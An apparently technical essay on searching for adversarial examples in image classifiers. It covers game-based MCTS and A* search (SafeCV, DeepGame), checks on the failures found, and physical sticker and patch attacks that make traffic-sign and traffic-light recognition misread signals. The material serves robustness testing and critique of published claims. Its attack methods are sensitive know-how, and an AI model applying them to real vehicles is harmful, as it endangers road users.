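The best next feature depends only on the current picture, because the reward depends only on the last one. For example, whitening p and then r produces the same picture as whitening r and then p, and the same moves from there lead to the same rewards. If the number of moves were capped, the best choice could also depend on how many remain.

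Choosing moves at random does not help a player, because a random mixture earns the average of what the moves would earn separately, and that average cannot exceed the best of them. Randomness helps in rock-paper-scissors because both players choose at once, so a predictable player loses. In this game the players take turns and each sees the other's last move, so neither has a choice to hide.

With such simple strategies, the time needed to solve the game exactly grows only polynomially with the number of states. But the number of states grows roughly as the number of available changes raised to the power of the number of moves in the longest play. Wicker and colleagues estimate about 1000^20 states (10^60) for the small pictures in MNIST and CIFAR10, and 50,000^100 (about 10^470) for ImageNet photographs. Standard exact methods, such as linear programming and value iteration, cannot handle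 games this large.

Both figures are rough. The bases are close to the number of pixels (784 for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a CIFAR10 picture), but the formula uses the number of dimensions, which is three times larger for a colour image. The exponent of 100 is also low, since every ImageNet failure shown in the same paper took more than 100 pixel changes, and some took over 2,000.

A game tree counts the same picture many times, once for each order in which the players could have made the changes. Twenty different pixels can change in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Zhang made one of DeepGame's searches faster by skipping pictures it had already visited. This does not make the game solvable, because there are still about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,000, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10^25 years.

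Exhaustive checking is feasible only for failures that need very few changes to the input. In a dashboard photograph of 12,544 pixels, a tester who turns one pixel fully black or fully white has 25,088 pictures to try. Changing two pixels gives about 315 million pictures, which would take more than three and a half days to check at a thousand queries per second. Changing three gives over two trillion, which would take more than 80 years at the same speed, so a tester looking for three-pixel failures has to choose which plays to try.

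## Running the search with Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the results of earlier plays to choose which plays to try next. It stores these results in a tree with the original picture at its root. Each branch is a move, and each node is the state of the game after that move. Every node records the number of plays that have passed through it and the sum of their rewards.

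### One iteration

Each iteration has four steps. In the first, selection, the program starts at the root and follows recorded moves down the tree, favouring those that did well or that it has seldom tried. It stops at a leaf, a node with no recorded moves below it. In the second, expansion, it adds one or more moves below the leaf.

In the third step, simulation, both players move at random from the new node until the picture reaches the target class or leaves the search ball. The program does not add these random moves to the tree, which keeps the tree small. In the fourth step, backpropagation, the program computes the reward for the finished play and adds it to every node on the path from the new node to the root.

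In a photograph of a red traffic light, for example, the program follows the tree to a keypoint on the lamp and then to a white pixel there, and adds a second keypoint, on the lamp's housing, as a new move. Random play from that point ends when the network classifies the image as green after five pixels have been changed. The reward in the original game is 1/5, so the program adds 0.2 to the total reward of each node on the path and 1 to its visit count. The next time the program reaches the lamp, the average reward there will include this play.

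After a number of iterations, the program commits to a move by making one of the root's children the new root. If player II is cooperative, the program chooses the child with the highest average reward. If player II is an adversary, Wicker and colleagues have the program choose the child with the lowest average reward instead, and if player II is nature, the program samples the child from the saliency map. The search then continues from the new root and never returns to the other children.

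Choosing the child with the highest average reward can discard the closest failure. Suppose every play through one child ends in a failure at distance 3, for an average reward of 0.33. Of the plays through another child, one in ten ends in a failure at distance 1 and the rest leave the ball at distance 11, for an average of 0.18. The program commits to the first child, although the nearest failure lies below the second. The tester still gets that failure if the program had already found and saved it.

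Wicker and colleagues describe expansion in two ways. Their pseudocode adds all of the leaf's children and runs a random play from each, while the overview in their appendix adds a single child, drawn according to the keypoints' weights. For a picture with 50 keypoints, one iteration at the root would therefore run 50 random plays under the pseudocode but only one under the overview. This difference affects how to read their plots, because they sometimes show the number of iterations and sometimes the number of simulations.

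### Weighing good moves against untried ones

Selection needs a rule for dividing plays between moves that have done well and moves that the program hardly knows. In the extended game, where the reward is the distance itself, Wu and colleagues give each child the weight

d · n′/r′ + √(2 ln n / n′)

Here d is the radius of the search ball, n′ is the number of visits to the child, r′ is the sum of the distances at which those plays ended, and n is the number of visits to the parent. The first term is d divided by the child's average distance, r′/n′. It equals 1 if plays typically end at the edge of the ball and 2 if they end halfway out. The second term is large for a child with few visits compared with its parent. The program then divides each weight by the sum of all the children's weights and uses the results as probabilities.

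Suppose d is 10 and the parent has ten visits, shared among three children.

| Child | Summed distances | Visits | First term | Second term | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| B | 24 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 2.49 | 0.27 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.24 | 3.74 | 0.40 |

C has the shortest average distance, 4, and is the most likely choice. If the program picks C and the play ends in a failure at distance 2, C's record becomes (14, 4) and its probability rises to 0.41. If the play leaves the ball at distance 11 instead, the record becomes (23, 4) and the probability falls to 0.34, below A's 0.37. With so few visits, one unlucky play can change which child the program is most likely to pick.

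The original game uses the standard formula, which adds the same second term to the average reward. The reward is one divided by the distance, so the first term is now much smaller. If every play through a child had ended at that child's average distance, the weights would be 1.27 for A, 1.36 for B and 1.49 for C. B would rank above A even though its distances are longer, only because it has one fewer visit.

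The imbalance is far worse on large photographs. A failure after 113 pixel changes gives a reward of about 0.009, and one after 287 changes gives about 0.003. After 20 plays, the second term is 2.45 for a child with one visit and 1.73 for a child with two, a gap more than 100 times the difference in reward. The program would therefore spread its plays almost evenly over the children, whatever it had found. Multiplying by d, as Wu and colleagues do, puts the two terms on a similar scale.

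Their rule also differs from standard MCTS in that it draws a child at random, in proportion to its weight, instead of always taking the child with the highest weight. If the three averages in the table stayed the same over thousands of plays, the second term would shrink towards zero and the probabilities would settle at 0.35, 0.22 and 0.43. More than a fifth of the plays would still go to the worst child. That is wasteful if the averages are reliable, but it gives the search a better chance of finding a rare close failure in a branch with a poor average.

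### Settings in the original experiments

In Wicker and colleagues' experiments, each move sets one pixel to an extreme of its range. Player II cooperates with player I in the search as a whole but acts as nature during random play. During random play, player I draws a keypoint with probability proportional to its response strength.

Two conditions control the running time. The first, tc₁, ends the whole search, and the second, tc₂, determines when the program commits to a move. For the comparison on handwritten digits and small colour pictures, the paper's text sets tc₁ to 20 seconds and tc₂ to 60 seconds, while the table of results gives a time limit of one minute. The two settings seem inconsistent, because a single move would get three times as long as the whole search.

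A program that followed the pseudocode literally would spend 60 seconds on the first move and then stop, because the overall limit would already have passed. This agrees with the table but allows only one committed move. If the two values are swapped in the text, the program commits to a move every 20 seconds and stops after three. Under either reading, the committed moves could not have produced the reported failures, which changed 14.1 pixels on average for the digits. The program must therefore have returned the best failure from its random plays, although the pseudocode returns the picture at the root.

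For other experiments, Wicker and colleagues used a stopping rule they call 1/ε-convergence, which ends the search once the best failure has not improved for 1/ε iterations, rounded up. They used values of ε such as 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to 10 and 20 iterations.

### Convergence and the flat curve

Wu and colleagues state as a lemma that the best failure found so far never gets worse as the search continues. A tester can therefore stop the search at any time and keep a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius. But the same is true of any program that stores its best result, including one that changes pixels blindly, so the lemma doesn't indicate how close the bound is to the true radius.

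A stronger guarantee is that the search finds the best failure once it has explored the whole tree. This covers only pictures that the permitted moves can produce. For example, if each move turns a pixel fully black or fully white, the tree won't contain a closer failure that needs a mid-grey pixel. The guarantee also fails if the program commits to a move early and discards the branch that contains the best failure. Even for small pictures, the tree is far too large to explore in full.

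The paper's evidence for convergence in practice is a set of plots in which the best distance levels off. This shows only that recent plays found nothing closer. Suppose each play has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a closer failure. Ten plays in a row would all miss with probability 98%, and 20 would with probability 96%, so either stopping rule would nearly always end the search too soon. Even if the chance were one in four, ten plays in a row would all miss about one time in 18.

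The plots make the search look more settled than it is. Each shows the best distance so far, the distance from the current iteration, and the average over the last ten iterations. Wicker and colleagues treat the average approaching the other two curves as evidence of convergence. But when an iteration finds no adversarial example, the program reports the earlier best result in its place, so all three curves meet exactly after ten unsuccessful iterations in a row. The plot would look the same whether the search had reached the optimum or had stopped finding adversarial examples.

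The plots cover three kinds of network and are more useful for some than for others. On MNIST, the program changed the network's classification of a 2 to a 7 and of a 6 to a 5 by altering two pixels in each image, and both curves went flat in fewer than 50 iterations. Wicker and colleagues say they confirmed that these results were optimal but do not describe how. A simple check would be to turn each of the 784 pixels black and then white, which takes at most 1,568 queries, and see whether any single change is enough. Other digits needed four or six changes, and checking every smaller set of changes for those would take far too many queries.

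On the traffic-light network, the program found one-pixel changes that made the network fail in eight simulations, or about 0.3 seconds. No change can affect fewer than one pixel, so these are optimal by pixel count regardless of the curve. But this network is so fragile that a quick result is only weak evidence in favor of the tree search, just as it is for SIFT.

The four ImageNet failures with 113 to 287 changed pixels came from the third network, VGG16. Wicker and colleagues show the search over 20 simulations for two of the images, a great white shark that the network classified as a tiger shark after 113 changes and a crutch that it classified as a bakery after 143. They describe the convergence as clear, but there is no independent check that these distances are close to the smallest possible. Twenty random plays cover a tiny fraction of the game on a photograph with about 50,000 pixels.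 With one play per simulation, the program cannot have tried every keypoint as a first move if the photograph has more than 20.

### A\* search in DeepGame

DeepGame can also look for failures with A\*, a search method that doesn't use random play. A\* keeps a list of the pictures it has reached and scores each one by adding the distance travelled from the original to an estimate of the distance still to go. It takes the picture with the lowest score off the list, then generates the pictures one move away and adds them with their scores. It repeats this until the picture it takes is misclassified.

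Wu and colleagues base the estimate on the network's confidence margin. If the margin between "4" and "9" is 0.6 and each unit of distance can close it by at most 0.2, the input must change by at least 3 more units before the network switches its answer. An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. With an admissible estimate, the first failure A\* takes from the list is the closest one the moves can reach, which is why DeepGame also uses A\* for lower bounds.

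This guarantee slows the search, because an admissible estimate is often much too low. Pictures near the original therefore keep low scores, and the program works through a huge number of them before going farther out. To find failures sooner, Wu and colleagues multiply the estimate by a constant. The larger estimate may exceed the true remaining distance, which makes it inadmissible.

Suppose picture P is at distance 1 from the original with an estimated 4 remaining, and picture Q is at distance 3 with an estimated 2.5 remaining. Their scores are 5 and 5.5, so ordinary A\* continues from P. If the program multiplies the estimates by 10, the scores become 41 and 28, and it continues from Q. The search now favours pictures that are closer to a misclassification and gives much less weight to the distance already moved, so the misclassification it finds may not be the closest one to the original.

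Unlike MCTS, this search gives the same result every time for the same picture and settings. It also uses small changes in confidence, which a random play does not use until the class changes, so it needs the network's scores as well as its labels. It does not need a correct limit on how fast the network's output can change, because a wrong limit only rescales the estimate, which the tester is already rescaling on purpose.

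A\*'s weakness is the number of moves it must consider at each step. A handwritten digit has 784 dimensions that can each go up or down, so a full expansion of one picture can produce 1,568 new ones, and the program must query the network to score each one. The confidence margin can also misdirect the search. If several changes together cause a failure but none reduces the margin on its own, the margin doesn't guide A\* toward them, while random play might find the combination by chance.

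### Faults to look for in a run

Small pictures often have too few keypoints. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has little room for the blurred copies that SIFT compares. Player I has no choice to make if there is only one keypoint, and if there are none, the weights are undefined because their formula divides by a total response of zero. A tester should print the number of keypoints before the search and check afterwards where the changed pixels fall. If they all lie in one small patch, the map has probably confined the search. Enlarging the picture first, as *SafeCV* allows, may help, and using superpixels avoids the problem.

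Many random moves have no effect. On a black background, half of them lower a pixel that is already at 0. Drawing the same pixel twice also wastes moves. If a program draws 20 pixels around one keypoint with a standard deviation of two pixels, about four of the 190 pairs of draws will land on the same pixel, and the second draw will either do nothing or reverse the first. A play with many more moves than changed pixels is a sign of this problem. The program can skip moves that leave the picture unchanged and store the results for pictures it has already classified, much as Zhang did for one of DeepGame's searches.

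With too few queries, a tree search can do no better than random play. If most children of the root have one visit or none, their averages contain almost no information to guide the search. Large photographs use up queries quickly. A play that ends after 113 changes takes 113 queries if the program checks the class after every pixel, so 20 such plays take 2,260. A tester can double the budget and see whether the best distance falls. If it does, the first budget was too small, but the search may still be stuck even if the distance stays the same.

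*SafeCV* has a setting that saves queries by changing several pixels between checks, but the play can then overshoot. If the program changes 50 pixels at a time and the class switches after the third batch, the recorded distance is 150 even if 101 changes were enough. Another setting controls how many pixels the program removes at each "backtracking" step, which would bring such a failure closer to the original. Testers who use different values can get different severities for the same network, so they should report both settings.

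Random play also makes the result depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Each convergence plot shows a single run. If five seeds give best distances of 113, 120, 150, 190 and 240, the smallest is a valid upper bound, but the spread shows that most runs stopped well short of what was possible. Similar results across seeds would be more reassuring. They still wouldn't be conclusive, because every run starts from the same keypoints and could miss the same part of the picture.

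### State of the software

The package index piwheels lists three releases of *SafeCV*, two on 14 October 2017 and the last, version 0.0.3, on 10 January 2018. The software depends on packages that have changed a great deal since then, including Keras for the networks and OpenCV for the keypoints. The person who repaired the code warns users to install a particular version of OpenCV's extended package instead of the usual one.

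Even a working copy of *SafeCV* may not reproduce the published comparison, because the package may never have included the code behind it. According to its documentation, *SafeCV* contains two algorithms, a single random play guided by the saliency map and a Monte Carlo tree search. A two-player version was to follow "later" for studying MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, the two datasets on which Wicker and colleagues compared their game with other methods. The package reports severity only as an L0 distance.

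Wu and colleagues released DeepGame separately, and Zhang was still able to modify it in 2022. For a new test, rewriting the tree search may be easier than repairing either package, because the four steps take little code and OpenCV still supplies the keypoints. A new version also lets the tester record the seed, the number of queries and the best distance after each play, which the published plots show only in part.

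## Checking the failures the search reports

When the search stops, it returns an altered picture and its distance from the original. The network classifies the two pictures differently, but that alone does not prove an error. A tester still has to check that the network classified the original correctly, that the failure recurs, that a person can still tell the right answer, that the change could happen in use, and that every changed pixel is necessary.

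The traffic-light test is a good case for these checks. Wicker and colleagues ran the search twice on a set of 1,000 dashboard photographs. The first run was untargeted. The second targeted green, so it left out the photographs that the network already classified as green. About 500 remained, and the search altered each of them so that the network classified it as green.

| | Any wrong class | Green only |
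|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | about 500 |
| Average dimensions changed | 4.85 | 3.23 |
| Equivalent in pixels, at three dimensions each | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Average time per photograph | 0.303 s | 0.21 s |

Each move applied to all three channels of a pixel, so dividing the average number of changed dimensions by three gives about 1.6 pixels in the first run and just over one in the second. These averages are lower bounds, because a channel already at the end of its scale does not count as changed. Turning a pure red pixel white, for example, changes two dimensions instead of three. If all three channels did change every time, a single pixel was enough for at least 460 of the 500 photographs in the second run.

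The first run has the higher average, which is odd because an untargeted test is easier. If the first run did as well as the second on the 500 photographs they shared, the other 500 must have needed at least 6.47 dimensions on average. Either the network's green answers were about twice as hard to change, or the first run often missed the closest failure. Wicker and colleagues do not break the figures down by class.

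### The original, the repeat and the saved file

If the network classifies an unaltered image of a red light as green, and changing one pixel makes it classify the image as red, the search reports a failure even though the new classification is correct.

This probably happened in the traffic-light test. Wicker and colleagues report accuracy above 90%, but their training plot peaks at about 87% on test images. At those rates, the network would misclassify 100 to 130 of 1,000 typical unaltered photographs. Wicker and colleagues do not mention removing these. Some of the 500 photographs in the second run may therefore have shown green lights that the network had missed, and others may have shown no traffic light at all. The dangerous case is a red light that the network reclassifies as green, and they do not say how many of the 500 were of that kind. Comparing the network's first answer with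 each photograph's label would show which ones it had already misclassified, and would take one query per photograph.

The second check is to send the altered picture to the network again. Some networks have layers that randomly switch off parts of the network during training. If the tester forgets to disable these layers, the network's answer for the same picture can vary between queries.

The tester should then save the picture, reload it and repeat the query. The search program works with decimal values between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file has 256 levels per channel, about 0.004 apart, so rounding can erase a change of 0.001. Changes that set a value to 0 or 1 are preserved because both are exact levels. Saving the file also exposes values outside the permitted range, like those in some of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's pictures. PNG keeps every pixel exactly, whereas JPEG discards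 fine detail and can smear a lone white pixel into its neighbours. If the system under test receives JPEG files, the failure must still occur after compression.

### What a person sees

For the third check, someone who has not seen the original names the class of the altered picture. Wicker and colleagues describe the traffic-light photographs as easy for people to classify, but they report no test with viewers.

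The viewer needs to see the picture at the resolution the network received. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) used four collections of street photographs, and in one the average traffic light is 11 pixels wide and 23 high. Shrinking such a photograph to a tenth of its width and height would leave the light about one pixel wide and two high. One white pixel could then cover the lamp. The network's new answer would be wrong about the street, but nobody could tell the lamp's colour from the picture either.

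The viewer also has to know the classes. One of the ImageNet failures, a great white shark that the network classified as a tiger shark, is doubtful because many people could not name either species from an unaltered photograph.

Sometimes people agree with the network's supposedly wrong answer, in which case the network has hardly made a mistake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, studied patterns meant to look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a network. The patterns from an earlier method often kept the word "STOP" or the number of a speed limit, and 68% of participants in a user study took them for real signs.

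None of this requires the change to be invisible, and a change with a low L0 distance can still be visible. If the dashboard photograph is printed 10 cm wide, each pixel is about 0.9 mm across, and a white pixel on a dark road is easy to spot. Raising every value in the photograph by one brightness step changes up to 37,632 dimensions, yet hardly anyone would notice. The L2 distance of that change is about 0.76, compared with 1.73 for turning a single pixel from black to white.

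The visibility of a change matters if the concern is an attacker who wants to avoid attention, though a visible change may be good enough if it looks ordinary, such as a sticker that resembles graffiti. If the concern is dirt or glare, the change can be visible as long as people can still name the colour of the light.

### From the network's pixels to the camera's

The fourth check is whether anything could produce the altered picture in use. A pixel in the network's input usually doesn't correspond to a single camera pixel. Suppose a camera records 1,120 by 1,120 pixels and the software averages each block of 10 by 10 to make the 112 by 112 picture. A faulty sensor pixel would then change the value of the network's pixel by at most 1% of the scale, whereas the search can change it by the full scale. Reproducing the failure would take something that whitens all 100 camera pixels in the block,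 such as a reflection or a small bright lamp. The tester can try this by editing the full-size photograph and letting the system shrink it as usual.

A mark on the lens is another possible cause. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a sticker with dots on the camera, so that an attacker doesn't need to touch the object in view. But such a mark stays in the same part of the frame while the traffic light moves through it, so a failure that depends on a dot right beside the lamp would soon end.

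Both founding papers describe their traffic-light example as somewhat artificial, because a car's controller would also use other sensors. Whether the network's failure makes the car fail depends on the rest of the system.

### Removing needless changes

Random play often changes pixels that contribute nothing to the error. To undo these changes, the tester restores one pixel at a time and keeps the restoration if the network's output is still wrong. A full pass takes one query per changed pixel. The tester repeats the pass until restoring any one of the remaining changed pixels would correct the output.

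The order in which the tester restores pixels can affect the result. Take the invented network from the four-pixel game, which fails if p is white or if r and s are both white, and suppose the search returns a picture in which p, r and s are white. If the tester restores p first, the failure remains, but restoring either r or s would then remove it, so the distance is 2. If the tester restores r and then s, only p is still changed, so the distance is 1. Trying several orders takes little computation when few pixels have changed.

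Trimming helps most with failures that change many pixels. Wicker and colleagues changed 2,553 pixels in a photograph before the network classified it as a castle, and they note that they did not refine the result. Restoring pixels in batches of 100 first would save many queries. Even a one-pixel traffic-light failure may shrink when measured in dimensions, since changing one of the pixel's three channels might be enough. Trimming produces a new image, which has to pass the earlier checks again.

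### The dispute over printed pictures

An altered picture can pass most of these checks on a computer and still fail to mislead a network once it is printed and photographed. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that altered signs would usually fail in this way when seen from a moving car. They used three white-box methods to alter photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a network that locates and labels objects in a scene, would miss the sign. They printed 100 signs in each version on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

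| Printed signs | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one step along the gradient | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by an optimiser (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 m, but at 1.5 m YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that an alteration works only over a small range of distances, so an approaching car would recognise the sign in most frames and could take a majority vote across them.

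Lu and colleagues report that between 82% and 93% of the alterations stopped working at 1.5 m. This result is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance. The percentages match 23, 24 and 26 out of the 28 unaltered signs that YOLO found, so they seem to be based on 28 pictures. In a separate test, they drove towards altered signs fixed to a real stop sign, and YOLO rarely misclassified them. It once mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames, which Lu and colleagues attribute to ordinary error.

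Wicker and colleagues set out to rebut this. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered the pictures with their search until YOLO misclassified them, and printed one. They photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens, and one of them as a pizza, but labelled the lights in the comparison photographs correctly. They wrote that their examples "defeat these claims".

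Lu and colleagues claimed that adversarial examples made with the methods of the time fail in most frames, and they left open whether someone could build one that works under most viewing conditions. One print is enough to refute the broader claim that no adversarial example survives a change of view, but answering Lu and colleagues requires knowing how often the print misled YOLO. Wicker and colleagues do not state how many photographs they took or what share of them misled YOLO. Even if five randomly chosen viewpoints had all produced errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, and that rate would apply only to this print, not to everything the search finds.

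They credit the result to SIFT's tolerance of rotation and rescaling. But SIFT only helps to choose where the changes go, and the network that classifies the image may respond differently to the same change at a different size. Suppose the search turns one black pixel white, and someone photographs the print from twice the distance. The white spot now covers a quarter of a pixel, which gets a value of 0.25. SIFT may well find the lamp again, but if the mistake requires a value of 0.8 at that spot, the network will now classify the light correctly.

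The strength of the changes may explain the result better. The search pushed pixels to the end of the scale, while the one-step method of Lu and colleagues moved each value by at most a fifth of the scale. Strong contrast should survive printing and blurring better than weak contrast.

### Objects designed for many viewpoints

Other researchers soon answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the change of view part of the search. For an original x and a target class y, their method looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

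E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or lighting, and E is the average over many of them. The first term rewards high confidence in the wrong class across all these views. The second penalises visible differences, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by an ImageNet classifier. In 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, some other wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The method is white-box, and fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

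The game could use the same idea without gradients. The program could classify 20 randomly rotated, resized and dimmed copies of each altered picture, and end the play only when most of them are misclassified. That would take 20 times as many queries, or about six seconds for a traffic-light photograph at the original speed. The distances would probably rise, but the failures would be more likely to persist when the picture is seen through a camera.

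In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a Speed Limit 45 sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They point out two limits that a digital search can ignore. The change must be strong enough for a camera to register, and an attacker cannot control the background behind the sign.

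Their networks only classified signs that had already been cropped from the scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the altered signs did not fool detectors, which must first find the sign. Within two months, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), from the same group, claimed the first examples that did fool detectors.

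### Tests on working vehicles

Cars on the market do not act on a single frame from a single network, so the question for physical tests is now whether an attack fools the whole car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a network, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each against two publicly available networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign type. They ran each combination three times at up to 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

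Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not designed for. Both involved the same car's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs, but three successes out of three are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

Wang and colleagues think memory is a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least 60 seconds after it went out of sight, even if they had seen it for only one second. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were 20 such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance of working at each, it would hide the sign throughout only 12% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each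 of the 20 moments would make the sign appear in 88% of approaches.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. All six attacks failed against the one car that did not store signs in memory, and the car that two attacks defeated did store them.

Results for false signs fit the argument better. Ma and colleagues designed patterns to look like logos or graffiti, which had an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting and types of sign. The rate was 97% on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. They designed the patterns with full access to other networks, then used them on the cars without knowing how the cars' systems worked. The 97% rate is much higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, but the two attacks have opposite aims, so the difference does not show that cars became easier to mislead between the two studies.

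In the closest physical counterpart to the traffic-light test, Pavlitska and colleagues placed printed patches up to 80 cm wide under real traffic lights and let a research vehicle drive itself towards them. They used white-box access to design the patches, which were meant to make red lights be recognised as green. The vehicle combined its camera networks with a detailed map and information from earlier frames.

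Under a bright, clear sky, the patches only slightly lowered the system's confidence. Under cloud, they could make it classify a red light as green, though not consistently. At medium distances, the vehicle sometimes kept its speed towards a red light. Closer than 7 m, the system occasionally classified the light correctly again, and the vehicle then alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 m, the system always recognised the red light, but too late for the vehicle to stop before the line. Where a junction had several lights for the same lane, a patch under one of them had no effect because the system relied on the others.

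Lu and colleagues were therefore partly right about distance and about combining frames, but a car that recognises the light only at the last moment can still end up in the junction. These patches were also far larger than one pixel and designed to work from many viewpoints. Wicker and colleagues printed only a YOLO example. They found the Nexar network's one-pixel errors in stored photographs and did not try to reproduce any in front of a camera.

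## What can be concluded when no failure is found

Wicker and colleagues write that a network is safe when their algorithm cannot find an adversarial example, which is true only if the search has tried everything it needs to try. Tree search on a real photograph stops long before then. If it finds no adversarial example before stopping, it does not even improve the upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

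In the speed-limit picture, Wu and colleagues count a feature as robust because tree search found no change to it that caused a misclassification. This is a mistake, because the search tried only some of the possible changes to that feature, and one of the others might still cause an error.

A tester needs a further fact about the network to conclude anything about untested pictures. Both founding papers use a limit on how fast the network's confidences can change as the picture changes.

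### Covering the gaps between grid inputs

This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. For a class c, it is a number ħ_c such that, for any two inputs α and α′,

|N(α′, c) − N(α, c)| ≤ ħ_c · ‖α′ − α‖

If the constant for "4" is 5, moving a picture by 0.01 changes the network's confidence in "4" by at most 0.05. Every network built from the usual layers has such a constant as long as its inputs are bounded, though finding its value is a separate problem.

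The tester classifies every grid input in the search ball, meaning every picture that whole steps of size τ can reach. The constant then has to show that the class cannot change between them. The worst place is the centre of a grid cell, which is half a step from each corner in all n dimensions. Its distance from the corners is the covering radius:

r = ½(nτ^k)^(1/k)

| Distance | Covering radius | For 784 pixels and τ = 0.01 |
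|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 3.92 |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 0.14 |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.005 |

How far a grid input's class is sure to hold depends on its confidence margin g, the gap between its top class and the runner-up. As the picture moves, the top confidence can fall at the rate of its own constant while a rival's rises at the rate of another, so the margin shrinks by at most the sum of the two constants per unit of distance. Wu and colleagues therefore require, at every grid input α′ in the ball,

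r ≤ g(α′) / (largest sum of the constants for the top class and a rival)

They prove that, under this condition, the distance to the nearest failure on the grid exceeds the true maximum safe radius by at most r. That distance cannot be smaller than the true radius, because every failure on the grid is also a failure in the full input space.

The theorem does not extend to the L0 distance, a limitation stated in the paper. The centre of a cell differs from every corner in all n dimensions, so its L0 distance from the grid is n however small the steps are. The published severities for the traffic-light network are L0 distances, so the theorem could not provide matching lower bounds.

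Suppose a tester applies the condition to a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, measuring distance in L2. If the margin is 0.9 and the two constants add up to 10 (invented figures), the class stays the same within a distance of 0.9/10 = 0.09. The covering radius is 14τ, so τ can be at most about 0.0064, or 1.6 of the 255 brightness steps. There are about 2 × 10^25 ways to move just ten pixels up or down by τ each, and checking them all at a billion queries per second would take more than 700 million years.

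Checking these pictures would also be pointless, because they all lie within about 0.02 of the original, and the original's margin rules out a change of class within 0.09. The margin also rules out a change of class for every grid input that differs from the original by one step in up to 196 pixels. A sensible program would skip all of these inputs, although the theorem as written requires checking each one.

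Ruling out a change of class at larger distances takes far more queries. No margin exceeds 1, so with these constants a single query can rule out a change of class within a radius of at most 0.1. For a picture whose pixels are all well away from black and white, a ball of radius 0.2 has 2^784 times the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, so covering it takes at least 2^784 (about 10^236) queries, wherever the tester places them. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the time to solve the whole game grows only polynomially with d/τ but exponentially with the number of dimensions.

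The example also optimistically assumes a margin of 0.9 at every grid input in the ball. The condition has to hold at all of them, so the smallest margin determines τ.

### Two faults in the 2018 proof

The earlier version of this argument, by Wicker and colleagues, uses a much smaller covering radius. It assumes that every picture in the ball lies within L1 distance τ/2 of some grid input, and the proof's only justification is that this follows from the definitions.

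The assumption that the centre of a grid cell is at L1 distance τ/2 from each corner, where τ is the step size, holds only for a picture with one dimension. For example, with two pixels and a step of 0.2, a cell with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2) has its centre at (0.1, 0.1). The L1 distance from the centre to each corner is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, twice the assumed 0.1. With n dimensions, the distance is nτ/2.

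For inputs with n pixels, L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid inputs fill 1/n! of the space. That is half for two pixels, about 4% for four, and roughly one part in 10^1930 for a handwritten digit. A network could classify every grid input correctly, assign the same class to everything within τ/2 of each, and still have adversarial examples almost anywhere outside those balls.

Wicker and colleagues allow other distances if the balls cover the region, as L∞ balls of radius τ/2 would. But the Lipschitz constant must then limit the change in the network's output per unit of L∞ distance, and for an input with n dimensions it can be up to n times the L1 constant. For a digit image with 784 pixels, τ might have to be 784 times smaller.

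The other fault is in their "minimum confidence gap", ℓ. For every pair of inputs that the network puts in different classes, they measure how much its confidence in the first input's class differs between the two inputs, and they define ℓ as the smallest difference. Their theorem requires τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ.

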